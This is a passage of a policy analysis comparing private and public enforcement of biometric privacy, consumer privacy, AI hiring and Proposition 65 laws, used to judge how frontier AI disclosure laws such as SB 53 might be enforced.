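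In August 2024, the Illinois legislature limited each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same data by the same method. Under that limit, the hypothetical employer would owe at least $500,000 for collecting fingerprints, down from $2.5 billion. In *Clay v. Union Pacific* (2026), a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already in progress. One worker had claimed about 1,500 scans, potentially worth $7.5 million, according to Fisher Phillips' *Major Biometric Win for Business in Illinois*. The ruling doesn't bind Illinois state courts (Smith, Gambrell & Russell, 2026).

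New suits fell by 65 percent between 2024 and 2025. Settlement payments fell less, from more than $206 million to $136.6 million, because many older cases were still being resolved. Landes and Posner's theory of private enforcement predicts this drop in filings when the award shrinks.

Maatman and Riley report that some of the lawyers turned to the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretapping law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation, and applied it to the tracking code on ordinary websites. Many never intend to litigate. They send template letters to one company after another and settle for less than a defence would cost. Maatman and Riley are lawyers who defend companies, but their account is consistent with the role of defence costs in the expected-penalty formula.

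Sidley Austin's *Biometric Litigation Risks Endure Even Post BIPA Amendment* (2024) predicted that the limit would push lawyers toward cases involving more people. Some cases that advanced in 2026 fit that prediction. In August, a federal judge certified a class of more than 22,000 truck drivers against Union Pacific (Bott, 2026, *Union Pacific Loses Bid To Block BIPA Class Claims*), and in November another certified a class of Amazon Photos users (Clough, 2026, *Amazon Photos Users Get Class Cert In Illinois BIPA Suit*).

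### Whom the private lawyers sued

Most defendants were not technology companies. Harger examined 677 court filings and found that about 88 percent concerned employees and biometric time clocks. Her employer lobbies for technology companies and opposed SB 53, but a privacy group's count also consists mostly of employment suits. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Litigation Tracker* lists 182 suits, more than 100 of them by employees against employers. In the year before the 2024 amendment, about 75 of 349 cases in Illinois state courts were against small businesses, according to a US Chamber of Commerce brief quoted by the radio station Cities 92.9.

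Few of these companies seem to have been innocent. The violation is simple to prove because the employer either has a signed release or doesn't. The stronger complaint is that many violations did no damage. An employer that used fingerprints to track working hours without a signed release broke the act even if it never lost the data, but a public agency with a limited budget might well have sent it only a warning letter.

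Harger also argues that lawyers were the main beneficiaries. In eight consumer settlements, law firms received an average of $11.5 million per case, while individuals averaged $506, though this compares a whole firm's pay with one person's share. Fee caps averaged 30 percent, so most of the money was available to class members, although only those who filed a claim received any. Workers received more than consumers. Edgeworth Economics' *Analyzing Biometric Data Privacy Class Action Settlements* puts the average workplace settlement at $838 per class member before *Cothron* and $1,049 afterwards. These are substantial sums for people who mostly couldn't have proved a loss.

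### Texas after 2022

Texas sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in February 2022, nearly 13 years after its biometric privacy law took effect. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures $1.4 Billion Settlement* alleges that Facebook turned on a feature that suggested whom to tag in photos without explaining how it worked, and for more than a decade ran face recognition on virtually every face in the photos Texans uploaded. Meta, which called the suit meritless, settled in July 2024 and agreed to pay the $1.4 billion over five years.

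In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle two lawsuits. Only one was about biometric data, so it is unclear how much of the money is due to the biometric law.

Attorney General Ken Paxton needed private firms to win these cases. Through 2019, his office had signed only nine contracts with outside lawyers, none for a share of the winnings, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton is handing more of his office’s work* (2025). The state paid $143 million to the two firms in the Meta case, Keller Postman and McKool Smith. They worked 42,600 hours, and their fees came to about $3,100 an hour, according to a Reuters report reposted in XM's *Legal Fee Tracker*. Keller Postman's lead lawyer had joined the firm from Paxton's own office. Norton Rose Fulbright billed $156.5 million for the Google settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Norton Rose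 Fulbright Bills Texas $156 Million in Google Win* (2026).

In the summer of 2024, Paxton set up a permanent division to enforce Texas's privacy laws against technology companies, and over five years his office filed at least two dozen suits against them, according to KSAT's *Big Tech finds a foe in Texas’ robust consumer protection laws* (2026). A lawyer who advises technology companies told KSAT that Paxton has "also been winning". In May 2026, the office began investigating whether Meta's camera-equipped glasses collect biometric data without consent.

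The same record illustrates how politics affects public enforcement. In the last days of his campaign for the Republican Senate nomination, Paxton sued Netflix, WhatsApp and Discord, then cited his record against technology companies in his victory speech. Texas employers use fingerprint clocks too, but the state's known biometric suits are against Meta and Google. Paxton may have sensibly ignored harmless violations, or he may have seen no advantage in suing Texas employers. His choice of defendants fits either explanation.

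Texas lawmakers have since narrowed the statute. From January 2026, it no longer applies to using biometric data to develop or train AI, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. As a result, the attorney general can no longer enforce it against some of the companies most likely to collect faces in bulk. Illinois instead reduced the amount plaintiffs could win.

### The same Facebook feature in both states

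The Illinois and Texas cases can be compared directly because both challenged Facebook's photo-tagging feature. The Illinois class action began in 2015. In 2020, Facebook offered $550 million, then raised its offer to $650 million after the judge questioned whether the first was enough. The judge gave final approval in 2021. The table uses state populations from the 2020 census. It puts the Illinois class at 6.9 million Facebook users and assumes 20 million affected users in Texas, where the state's outside lawyers said only "tens of millions".

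| | Illinois class action | Texas attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Suit filed | 2015 | 2022 |
| Settlement | $650 million | $1.4 billion over five years |
| Per resident of the state | $51 | $48 |
| Per affected user | $94 | $70 |
| Recipients | About 1.6 million people, almost $400 each | State treasury |
| Lawyers' fees and expenses | $97.5 million in fees (15%) | $143 million (10%) |

The Texas settlement was more than twice as large as the Illinois one but slightly smaller per resident, and inflation will reduce the value of the later instalments. Illinois residents had to file a claim to be paid, and fewer than one in four did. Affected Texans received nothing directly, though taxpayers benefited. Texas's lawyers took a smaller percentage of the settlement than the lawyers in Illinois did, but they received more money in total.

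Texas's higher penalty doesn't seem to have produced a proportionally higher settlement. If each affected user counted as one violation, Texas could have asked for up to $500 billion, and the Illinois class for up to $34.5 billion. Texas settled for about 0.3 percent of its maximum, and the Illinois class for about 1.9 percent. Raising the penalty per violation probably adds little to a settlement once the theoretical total is far more than any court would order.

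A judge also had to decide whether the Illinois settlement was fair to the class, a safeguard the Texas settlement lacked. The Illinois settlement grew by $100 million after he expressed doubts. Lemos found this safeguard missing when attorneys general settle on behalf of citizens.

### Changes in what companies do

Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would shut down its face-recognition system and delete more than a billion face templates. That was eight months after the judge approved the Illinois settlement and three months before Texas sued, so the Texas case can't have caused the decision. The Illinois case may have contributed, but Facebook was also under a 2019 federal order that restricted its use of face recognition.

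A nonprofit's suit under the Illinois act changed a company's conduct more clearly. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photos from the internet to build a face-search tool. Under a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies in the United States access to its database. The plaintiffs sought no damages. Like the nonprofits suing the AI developers, they wanted a change in behaviour.

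The Illinois act seems to have changed ordinary employers' behaviour only after lawyers began suing under it. The plaintiff in *Cothron* alleged that White Castle first asked for her consent in 2018, ten years after the act took effect and more than a decade after the company began scanning her fingerprint.

Some companies withheld products instead. Harger notes that in Illinois, Google doesn't offer the Nest camera feature that recognizes familiar faces. She considers this a disadvantage for residents, and it is one for camera owners, but it may also be the protection the legislature intended for visitors who never agreed to a scan.

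Texas's law also kept products out of the state before anyone enforced it. In 2018, Google didn't offer users in Illinois or Texas a popular app feature that matched selfies with museum portraits. A possible $25,000 penalty for each user was apparently enough to deter a cautious company from launching a novelty, although it didn't persuade Facebook to turn off a feature central to its business. This is some evidence that an unenforced public law can change behaviour if the penalty grows with the number of people affected.

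The Illinois act also gives companies a reason to redesign products so that they don't control users' biometric data. In *G.T. v. Samsung* (2026), a federal appeals court held that a phone maker doesn't collect or possess face data merely because its software creates the data on the user's own device, according to Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains*. But that defence depends on the facts of each case, and in October 2026 a judge sent similar claims against Apple's Photos app to a jury (Bott, 2026, *Apple Faces Trimmed Down BIPA Trial Over Faceprint Claims*).

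### How far the comparison applies to AI developers

The comparison has weaknesses even for biometric privacy. Illinois required written releases and a published policy, so companies there had more ways to break the law. Private suits became common there only after the state's highest court interpreted the act broadly, so a right to sue doesn't guarantee enforcement. Texas's results depend heavily on one ambitious attorney general. The public record is also incomplete. Harger found that courts had dismissed 57 percent of the consumer suits, and an unknown number of those dismissals followed private settlements.

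Illinois's worst problem, suits against small firms over time clocks, would be unlikely to recur under a frontier AI law whose duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Instead, a few very rich developers would each face several suits over the same lapse, as has already happened to OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face.

The main strength of private enforcement in Illinois may not carry over to frontier AI disclosure laws. Workers knew they had used a fingerprint clock, the employer's payroll listed everyone else who had, and the case rested on the lack of a signed consent form. If an AI developer skips a test for biological-weapons risk, there is no comparable list of affected people, and outsiders can't see that the test was skipped.

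The Illinois act's duty to publish a policy on destroying biometric data is the part most like SB 53. In *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), a woman had used a workplace vending machine that read her fingerprint. A federal appeals court let her sue over the missing written release but not over the missing policy, because the company owed the duty to publish to the public at large. Illinois courts allow more of these suits, and under *Rosenbach* she could pursue the policy claim there. But the company held her fingerprint, and someone who looks for a developer's safety framework and doesn't find it has no comparable connection to the developer.

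A legislature could give such a person statutory damages anyway, but it would have to decide what number to multiply them by. If a developer with 10 million subscribers owed each of them $1,000, one late document would cost it $10 billion. *Cothron* shows the risk of leaving that decision to judges. They followed the text to a result they thought excessive and left the legislature to correct it, which took 18 months. A single fixed award to the first person to sue would avoid the multiplication, but it would have to be large enough to pay for the case.

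The Texas model has the opposite difficulty. Meta faced a possible penalty for every user, whereas the frontier AI laws cap the penalty for each violation without reference to the number of people affected. At a hypothetical $300 an hour, the 42,600 hours that Texas's lawyers spent on the Meta case would cost about $12.8 million, or nearly 13 maximum penalties under SB 53. Only a contested case about a developer's internal testing might take close to that many hours.

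Texas also benefited from suing late. By 2022, private plaintiffs in Illinois had litigated over the same feature for six years, defeated Facebook's main defences and shown that the company would pay. Enforcers of the frontier AI laws probably won't have earlier litigation like this to build on.

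## How often public-only disclosure rules are enforced

Texas's biometric settlements show what a determined attorney general can win, but two cases from one office are weak evidence of how often public enforcers act. The consumer privacy laws that states have passed since 2018 give a better estimate, because many attorneys general enforce similar rules and legislatures have barred almost all private suits. New York City's law on hiring algorithms is only one example, but it is closer to SB 53 because it requires companies to publish audits of AI systems.

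### Nineteen privacy laws

Francis, Hales and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Privacy Enforcement in 2025*, a Future of Privacy Forum report, count nineteen states with comprehensive consumer privacy laws, all in effect by January 2026. Mack, in *The Shift from Lawmaking to Enforcement*, counts twenty. The difference is probably Florida, whose law mostly covers companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. These laws generally let people see and delete the data a company holds about them and opt out of its sale. They also require companies to publish privacy notices, so an enforcer can often compare what a company says with what it does, as it can under SB 53.

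Seventeen of the nineteen state privacy laws leave enforcement to the attorney general's office, and Colorado also lets district attorneys sue. In California, the attorney general and a dedicated agency, CalPrivacy, enforce the act. Consumers there can sue only over certain data breaches, and they cannot use other violations of the act as the basis for a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, so public enforcers handle nearly everything else.

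The table combines that report with later announcements and Osano's *State of US Privacy Enforcement 2026* (2026), an e-book from a seller of privacy-compliance software. The counts for California and Minnesota run to November 2026 and the others to May 2026.

| State | Enforceable since | First public case | Delay | Known public cases | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | July 2020 | Sephora, August 2022 | 26 months | At least 19 | $32.4 million |
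| Connecticut | July 2023 | TicketNetwork, July 2025 | 24 months | 1 | $85,000 |
| Utah | December 2023 | Snap, June 2025 | 18 months | 1 | None yet |
| Texas | July 2024 | Allstate, January 2025 | 6 months | 1, plus 5 suits that double as warnings | None |
| Florida | July 2024 | Roku, October 2025 | 15 months | 1 | None yet |
| Minnesota | July 2025 | Polaris, November 2026 | 16 months | 1 | $150,000 |
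| Kentucky | January 2026 | Character Technologies, January 2026 | 8 days | 1 | None yet |
| The other 13 states | 2023 to 2026 | None known | | 0 | None |

By May 2026, Virginia's law had been in force for more than three years and Colorado's for almost three, with no known public case in either state. Excluding California and Florida, the state privacy laws had been in force for a combined total of about 28 years. They had produced four public cases, or one for every seven years a law was in force, and a single penalty of $85,000. The rate rises to about one case every three years if it includes five Texas suits against television makers, which accused them of breaking an older consumer law and gave notice of privacy-law violations in a footnote.

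It is therefore normal for a law to have no case in its first year. In the seven states that have acted, the median delay before the first case was 16 months. SB 53 had been in force for less than 11 months in late November 2026, so the lack of a case under it is weak evidence that California won't enforce it.

A Texas judge dismissed the Allstate suit because the court lacked jurisdiction over the company, Osano reports. California's attorney general won't face that problem with frontier developers headquartered in the state. New York and Illinois might have to show that a developer in San Francisco has enough connection to them, though selling its models there should usually suffice.

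Attorneys general have also kept using older laws against privacy violations. Arkansas, Indiana and Nebraska used their general consumer-protection statutes to sue General Motors over its sale of driving data. Counting only cases under the new privacy laws leaves out those suits, just as counting only SB 53 cases would leave out California's suit against OpenAI.

### Cure periods and private warnings

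Many violations never lead to a public case because the law gives companies a cure period, usually 30 or 60 days after they receive notice, to correct a violation and avoid a penalty. Until 2023, California's attorney general had to allow 30 days. Sephora, a cosmetics retailer, paid $1.2 million after it failed to fix alleged violations in that time. The state had accused it of selling customers' data without telling them and of ignoring browser signals they used to opt out.

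In July 2021, after a year of enforcement, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75 percent of the companies his office had notified had complied within 30 days. The rest were still within the 30-day period or under investigation. His office had not yet announced any penalties, so a count of public penalties would have missed this compliance.

Connecticut's annual enforcement reports cover more of the work that happens without a public case. Osano reports that the state sent cure notices to more than two dozen companies and that only TicketNetwork, a ticket seller, failed to act on its notice. The company's privacy policy was "largely unreadable", and it repeatedly told the state it had fixed problems when it hadn't. It paid $85,000 about 20 months after receiving the notice. The state's 2025 report disclosed 70 complaints under the privacy law. Oregon also publishes its figures. Osano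 gives them as 214 complaints and 38 closed matters involving cure letters, with no public case.

The public record in Connecticut therefore shows fewer than one in 24 of the companies the state confronted. *U.S. Privacy Enforcement in 2025* notes that attorneys general also send letters of inquiry without announcing them. Counts that include such activity are far higher. The *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) from Troutman, a law firm that defends companies, lists 307 activities by attorneys general through April 2026, but the list covers cybersecurity and AI as well as privacy.

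Warnings get companies to comply without the expense of a lawsuit, but they deter little. If a company can always avoid the penalty by fixing the problem after a letter arrives, its expected cost of breaking the law is close to zero, and it saves money by waiting. A chance to cure also works better for some breaches than others. A company can add a missing opt-out link within 30 days with little harm to its customers, but a developer that runs a skipped safety test after releasing a model has already exposed the public to the risk.

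Several states have let their cure periods expire or repealed them. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have none, although an attorney general can still choose to send a warning. Minnesota's case against the off-road vehicle maker Polaris shows how a warning can lead to a penalty. Law firm Benesch's client alert *California Keeps Its Foot On The Gas* (2026) reports that the attorney general sent Polaris a warning letter in November 2025. The company said it had corrected the problems, but later tests found that it was still mishandling opt-out requests. A year after the letter, it agreed to pay $150,000. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches $150,000 settlement with Polaris* (2026) calls the case the first action to enforce the state's privacy act.

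### What California gained from a dedicated agency

Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, doubted that his office could enforce the privacy act alone. In 2018, he told legislators that the lack of a private right of action would greatly increase his office's need for money and staff. The next year, he backed a bill that would have let consumers sue over any violation, but it died in a Senate committee.

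In 2020, California voters approved Proposition 24, which created CalPrivacy and guaranteed it $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living. That is five times the Department of Justice's estimate of the yearly cost of enforcing SB 53, and the legislature can't easily withhold it. Few states publish comparable figures for privacy enforcement, because the work usually falls to a consumer-protection section with other duties.

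| Cases under California's privacy act, to November 2026 | Attorney general | CalPrivacy |
|---|---|---|
| First case | August 2022 | March 2025 |
| Total cases | 9 | At least 10 |
| Cases since January 2025 | 6 | At least 10 |
| Total penalties | $22.9 million | $9.6 million |
| Median penalty | $1.4 million | About $770,000 |
| Largest penalty | $12.75 million (General Motors) | $2.975 million (FedEx) |

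The attorney general's total includes the General Motors settlement, which CalPrivacy and several district attorneys helped secure. The latest of his nine cases is a $1.8 million settlement with the ride-hailing company Lyft, according to *California AG Announces $1.8 Million Settlement with Lyft for CCPA Violations* (2026) by Hunton, a law firm that advises companies on privacy.

CalPrivacy added ten cases without displacing the attorney general's. His office brought three in the four and a half years before 2025 and six in the following 22 months, when CalPrivacy brought all of its cases. The agency was not the only cause of the increase, because California's mandatory cure period had ended and companies could no longer claim that the rules were new.

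CalPrivacy also pursues companies that an elected official would have little reason to sue. In August 2026, it fined an Iowa data broker $116,490, partly for registering late, according to CalPrivacy's *LocateSmarter, LLC* (2026). By November it had brought 17 actions against data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. California charges a broker $200 for each day it fails to register, and New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to charge a frontier developer $1,000 a day for a similar lapse. CalPrivacy's record suggests that a specialist office will enforce a filing duty even when the fines are small and the companies obscure. Texas has chosen better-known targets, sending warnings to companies with links to China, including TP-Link and Alibaba. Osano reports that the state named them publicly without disclosing its evidence.

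The agency's third advantage is technical skill. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) names two research technologists who helped with the cases against Hertz and the clothing retailer Filson. According to Hunton's *CalPrivacy Fines FedEx $2.975 Million for CCPA Violations Involving Online Tracking* (2026), the agency compared FedEx's privacy notice, which denied selling or sharing personal information, with the trackers running on its website. Of the privacy cases, this one most resembles a violation of SB 53's ban on false statements, and the agency could find the evidence with a web browser.

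Other states can share some of that skill. CalPrivacy and nine attorneys general, including California's, belong to the bipartisan Consortium of Privacy Regulators, which pools expertise and coordinates investigations. Its first joint result came against Polaris, which paid $910,986 to California and $150,000 to Minnesota. California, New York and Illinois could set up a similar group for their nearly identical AI laws at little cost.

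The agency's pace may still depend on who runs it. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Leader's Goal* (2026) reported that the agency's enforcement chief, Michael Macko, planned to bring more cases with a larger staff and a new auditing function. By November an acting chief had replaced him, and CalPrivacy's *Newsroom* announced that the executive director would leave in December.

### Local Law 144

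New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each race and sex with the rate for the group it selects most often. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The law doesn't expressly let applicants sue over a missing audit, but it preserves any right they already have to bring a civil action.

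For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices about the use of an automated tool, searching as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent).

Those figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some used no such tool, and others could decide that theirs fell outside the definition, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer that keeps a person involved can argue that the software only advises. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach, and the researchers named their paper for this problem. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) makes the same criticism and reports that employers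 published only nineteen audits in the law's first six months.

The published audits were mostly favourable. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all selection rates were above 80 percent of the most favoured group's, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have published nothing, either because they stopped using the tool or because they decided that the law didn't cover it. The city's rules also leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

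In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city department that enforces the law received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, operators failed to route about three-quarters of them correctly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective".

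The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. Staff had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer that published a flawed audit was therefore easier to catch than one that published none, which gives employers a reason not to disclose.

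The city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The main legislative change since then is the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study and report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study may lead to a better law, but Local Law No. 25 gives the department no new inspectors and still lets employers decide whether Local Law 144 covers them.

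### What the two records imply for frontier AI laws

SB 53 and its counterparts avoid part of New York City's problem because they use computing power and revenue to define which developers they cover. A developer therefore has much less room than an employer to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. It could dispute how much computing power went into a model, which outsiders can't measure exactly, but a company with billions in revenue that advertises a leading model would struggle to argue that it is exempt. If such a company has no safety framework on its website, it is almost certainly in breach.

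There are also far fewer companies to check, but a short list doesn't guarantee good monitoring. New York City's staff had only 32 companies to review, though that is more than the number of large frontier developers, and they missed almost everything the auditors found. Whoever checks a developer's framework has to know what a compliant one contains.

Complaints are unlikely to help much. In September 2025, Macko said CalPrivacy was receiving about 150 a week, because people notice when a website ignores their choices. Job applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, and New York City received two complaints in two years. Skipped safety tests are at least as hard to see, so attorneys general will have to rely on employees, rival companies and watchdogs such as the Midas Project.

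Violations will also be harder to prove than in most privacy cases. CalPrivacy's investigators can visit a website, opt out, record what the trackers do, and repeat the test on other devices. Outsiders can't repeat a developer's internal tests on an unreleased model. A better comparison is Minnesota's accusation that Polaris lacked formal written assessments of its data practices until April 2026. Minnesota's law lets the attorney general request those assessments and check whether the company has adequate ones. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no similar right to the test records behind a framework, so the office would need a subpoena.

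Time limits also make enforcement harder. Lyft settled 19 months after the attorney general began the sweep that led to its case, and Disney settled about two years after a sweep of streaming services. An investigation that slow would miss the one-year deadline that probably applies to SB 53's penalty, unless the developer agreed to extend it.

Privacy enforcement gives a rough estimate of how likely a case is. Outside California, states averaged about one public case each every seven years. If a state kept to that rate under its AI law, and every case targeted the same developer that had broken it, the developer's chance of being sued in a given year would be about 14 percent. That is far below the roughly 95 percent needed for a single $1 million penalty to make the hypothetical $2 million assessment worth running. California's attorney general has averaged about 1.4 privacy cases a year,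 which would be enough if that rate carried over to SB 53. But the office could choose among thousands of companies, many with violations visible on their websites, and that supply of easy cases won't exist under SB 53.

Privacy penalties also grow with the number of violations. The median penalty in California's 19 known privacy cases is $1.1 million, close to SB 53's maximum for one violation, even though the privacy act's base penalty is about $2,500 per violation. CalPrivacy found that Polaris committed at least five violations each time someone who had opted out visited its website. Failing to publish a framework doesn't create new violations with each visitor, so matching the median privacy penalty under SB 53 would take about the maximum for one violation.

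The attorney general may get better results from private letters. With so few developers, one lawyer could read every framework and write to each company about its gaps, and a developer that wants to stay on good terms with its home state would probably respond. Outsiders couldn't tell this from neglect, since neither produces a public case. Connecticut and Oregon have a simple solution: they publish how many complaints they received and how many warnings they sent. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to report each year, from 2027, on what developers' employees have disclosed to the office, but not on how many warnings followed.

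## California's Proposition 65 and suits by citizens after notice to the state

Public enforcers have brought few cases under disclosure laws, while private lawyers brought so many under Illinois's biometric privacy act that the legislature limited the damages. California's Proposition 65 has offered a compromise since the 1980s. Anyone can sue a business that fails to warn people about toxic chemicals, but must first notify the state and give its lawyers time to take over. A frontier AI law could use this procedure or one of several others that divide enforcement between the state and private plaintiffs.

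### How a private case works

California voters approved Proposition 65 in November 1986. The state publishes a list of about 900 chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. A business with at least ten employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before it knowingly exposes anyone to one of them. Exposures below a safe level need no warning, but the business has to prove that the exposure was low enough.

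CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026) reproduces the current text of Proposition 65. Any person may sue "in the public interest", as may the attorney general, district attorneys and some city lawyers. A private plaintiff need not have bought the product or lost money, but must first send a notice to the company, the attorney general and the local prosecutor, then wait more than 60 days. If the plaintiff alleges a missing warning, the plaintiff's lawyer must also sign a certificate of merit, stating that the lawyer has consulted an expert who reviewed data on the exposure and believes the case is reasonable and meritorious. The lawyer must give the supporting evidence to the attorney general but does not have to give it to the company.

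A public prosecutor can block a private suit only by suing over the same violation and pursuing the case diligently. An attorney general who thinks the private case has no merit must tell both sides in a letter, but the private plaintiff can still go ahead. If the court finds that there was no exposure and that the plaintiff's certificate of merit had no credible factual basis, it must treat the suit as frivolous, which can lead to sanctions.

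A company can owe up to $2,500 a day for each violation. The judge sets the amount after weighing the company's good faith, the penalty's effect on its finances and other factors. The enforcer keeps a quarter and a state fund receives the rest, according to Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017). A successful enforcer can also recover legal fees.

Once a case is filed, a judge must approve any settlement in which the company gives something up. The private enforcer must send the settlement papers at least 45 days before the hearing to the attorney general, who can object (Justia's *Section 3003* (2024)). The attorney general's guidelines on acceptable settlements don't bind the court (Justia's *Section 3200* (2024)). A company that settles after receiving the notice but before any suit doesn't need a judge's approval, because the enforcer only has to report that settlement to the attorney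 general.

### Who receives the money

Private enforcers served more than 5,000 notices in 2025, according to a count by defence lawyers in the National Law Review. The law firm Keller and Heckman counted 520 new and amended notices in June 2026 (*June 2026 Bounty Hunter Plaintiff Claims*, 2026).

The settlement figures below for 2015 through 2019 come from the California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlement Executive Summary 2018* and the matching summaries for the other years. The office's index, *Proposition 65 Settlements by Year*, lists no annual summary after 2019. The later figures come from *Proposition 65* (2025), a critical account by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) that credits the attorney general's data.

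| Year | Settlements | Total paid | Lawyers' fees and costs | Civil penalties | Payments in place of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 582 | $26.2 million | 68% | 19% | 13% |
| 2016 | 760 | $30.2 million | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| 2017 | 688 | $25.8 million | 76% | 19% | 6% |
| 2018 | 829 | $35.2 million | 77% | 17% | 5% |
| 2019 | 898 | $29.8 million | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| 2022 | More than 890 | $26.8 million | Not published | Not published | Not published |
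| 2023 | Not published | $50.2 million | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| 2024 | More than 1,300 | $101.5 million | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Payments in place of penalties usually go to a nonprofit for work related to toxic chemicals. In a letter about the 2013 settlements, the California Attorney General called the growth of these payments a "disturbing trend". They fell from 13 to 6 percent of total settlement money between 2015 and 2019, but the penalty share hardly changed, so the difference went to lawyers.

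Legal fees do more than plaintiffs' rewards to keep private enforcement going. In 2018, companies agreed to pay about $6 million in civil penalties, and the quarter that goes to plaintiffs came to about $1.5 million. Lawyers received $27.3 million, about 18 times as much.

Total settlement payments almost quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, while the number of settlements rose by less than half, so the average payment grew from about $30,000 to $78,000. CalChamber doesn't explain the increase, and without a breakdown by case, it could reflect a few very large settlements or a general rise in settlement amounts.

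### The complaint about bounty hunters

CalChamber calls private enforcers "bounty hunters" who use notices to extract settlements. The 2018 data partly support that charge. Four enforcers, two of them groups of individuals who shared a law firm, accounted for 59 percent of the year's settlements but only 27 percent of the money.

| Enforcer, 2018 | Settlements | Average payment | Lawyers' share |
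|---|---|---|---|
| Clients of Brodsky & Smith | 147 | $19,700 | 92% |
| Clients of the Chanler Group | 136 | $26,000 | 88% |
| Ecological Alliance | 125 | $13,500 | 93% |
| Shefa LMV | 79 | $17,300 | 85% |
| Center for Environmental Health | 56 | $130,500 | 70% |
| Environmental Research Center | 47 | $93,000 | 55% |

At a hypothetical $500 an hour, $13,500 pays for 27 hours of a defence lawyer's time, which isn't enough for a trial about chemical exposure. An innocent company would therefore save money by settling. The National Law Review reports 143 notices to restaurants in Santa Monica and much smaller settlements of $500. But the two nonprofits at the bottom of the table obtained larger payments and spent a smaller share on lawyers, so not every private enforcer fits this pattern.

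Judges haven't always stopped bad settlements. The California Assembly's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, gives four examples of settlements the attorney general objected to, three of which courts approved anyway. One let Bumble Bee Foods sell products with more mercury than before, without a warning. Another, over benzene from propane tanks, required warnings that the attorney general said would never reach consumers. In the third, the judge approved legal fees that he had provisionally said appeared excessive. The attorney general's office chose these examples to support a bill it had sponsored, so they don't show how often courts overrule its objections.

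The penalty can also be much smaller than the fees. Judge Lynne Hobbs's *Tentative Ruling* (2024) accepted a $5,000 penalty in a settlement that also provided $86,250 for the enforcer's fees and costs.

AB 2577 became law in September 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. It will require judges to find that a settlement benefits the public, which they may presume if it reduces exposure or adds a missing warning. If only the fees look wrong, a judge can approve the rest and decide the fees separately, so the company's changes aren't delayed. The new rules don't apply to settlements made before a suit is filed, which include many of the cheapest.

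The legislature can amend Proposition 65 only by a two-thirds vote of each house, and only in ways that further the measure's purposes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) lists three bills since 2022 that would have required private enforcers to provide more evidence or to share their evidence with the company, and all three failed. A frontier AI law passed as an ordinary statute would be much easier to amend.

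Businesses also complain that the law produces too many warnings. A label costs little, while leaving it off can cost $2,500 a day, so a company unsure whether it needs a warning has good reason to add one. CalChamber says shoppers learn to ignore the labels, which is plausible, but it cites no study of how they react.

In 2025, a federal judge ruled that California couldn't require warnings about acrylamide in food, a chemical that forms when starchy foods are fried or roasted. Scientists disagree about whether dietary acrylamide causes cancer, and the judge held that forcing companies to convey a disputed claim violated the Constitution. The attorney general appealed that June. The National Law Review reports that the order bars private enforcers as well as the attorney general. If private people can sue AI developers only on the public's behalf, one early case against the state may protect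 a developer from them too, though it wouldn't protect against ordinary private suits.

### What private enforcement has achieved

Companies can avoid both the warning and the lawsuits by removing the chemical. The Senate analysis quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta's list of products that companies reformulated because of Proposition 65 enforcement, including infant formula, children's jewellery, ceramic tableware and artificial turf.

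In a 2025 study, Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues at the Silent Spring Institute, a nonprofit research organization, conducted 32 interviews with people at large manufacturers and retailers (Food Packaging Forum's *California's Proposition 65 influences industry decision making, research shows*). Nearly 80 percent of the companies said the law had led them to reformulate products (EHN's *California law is pushing companies to ditch toxic chemicals*). The Hill's *California disclosure law prompting manufacturers to shift away from toxic compounds* reports that about 63 percent of manufacturers said it had also led them to change products sold in other states. Avoiding litigation was one of their motives, according to Scientific American.

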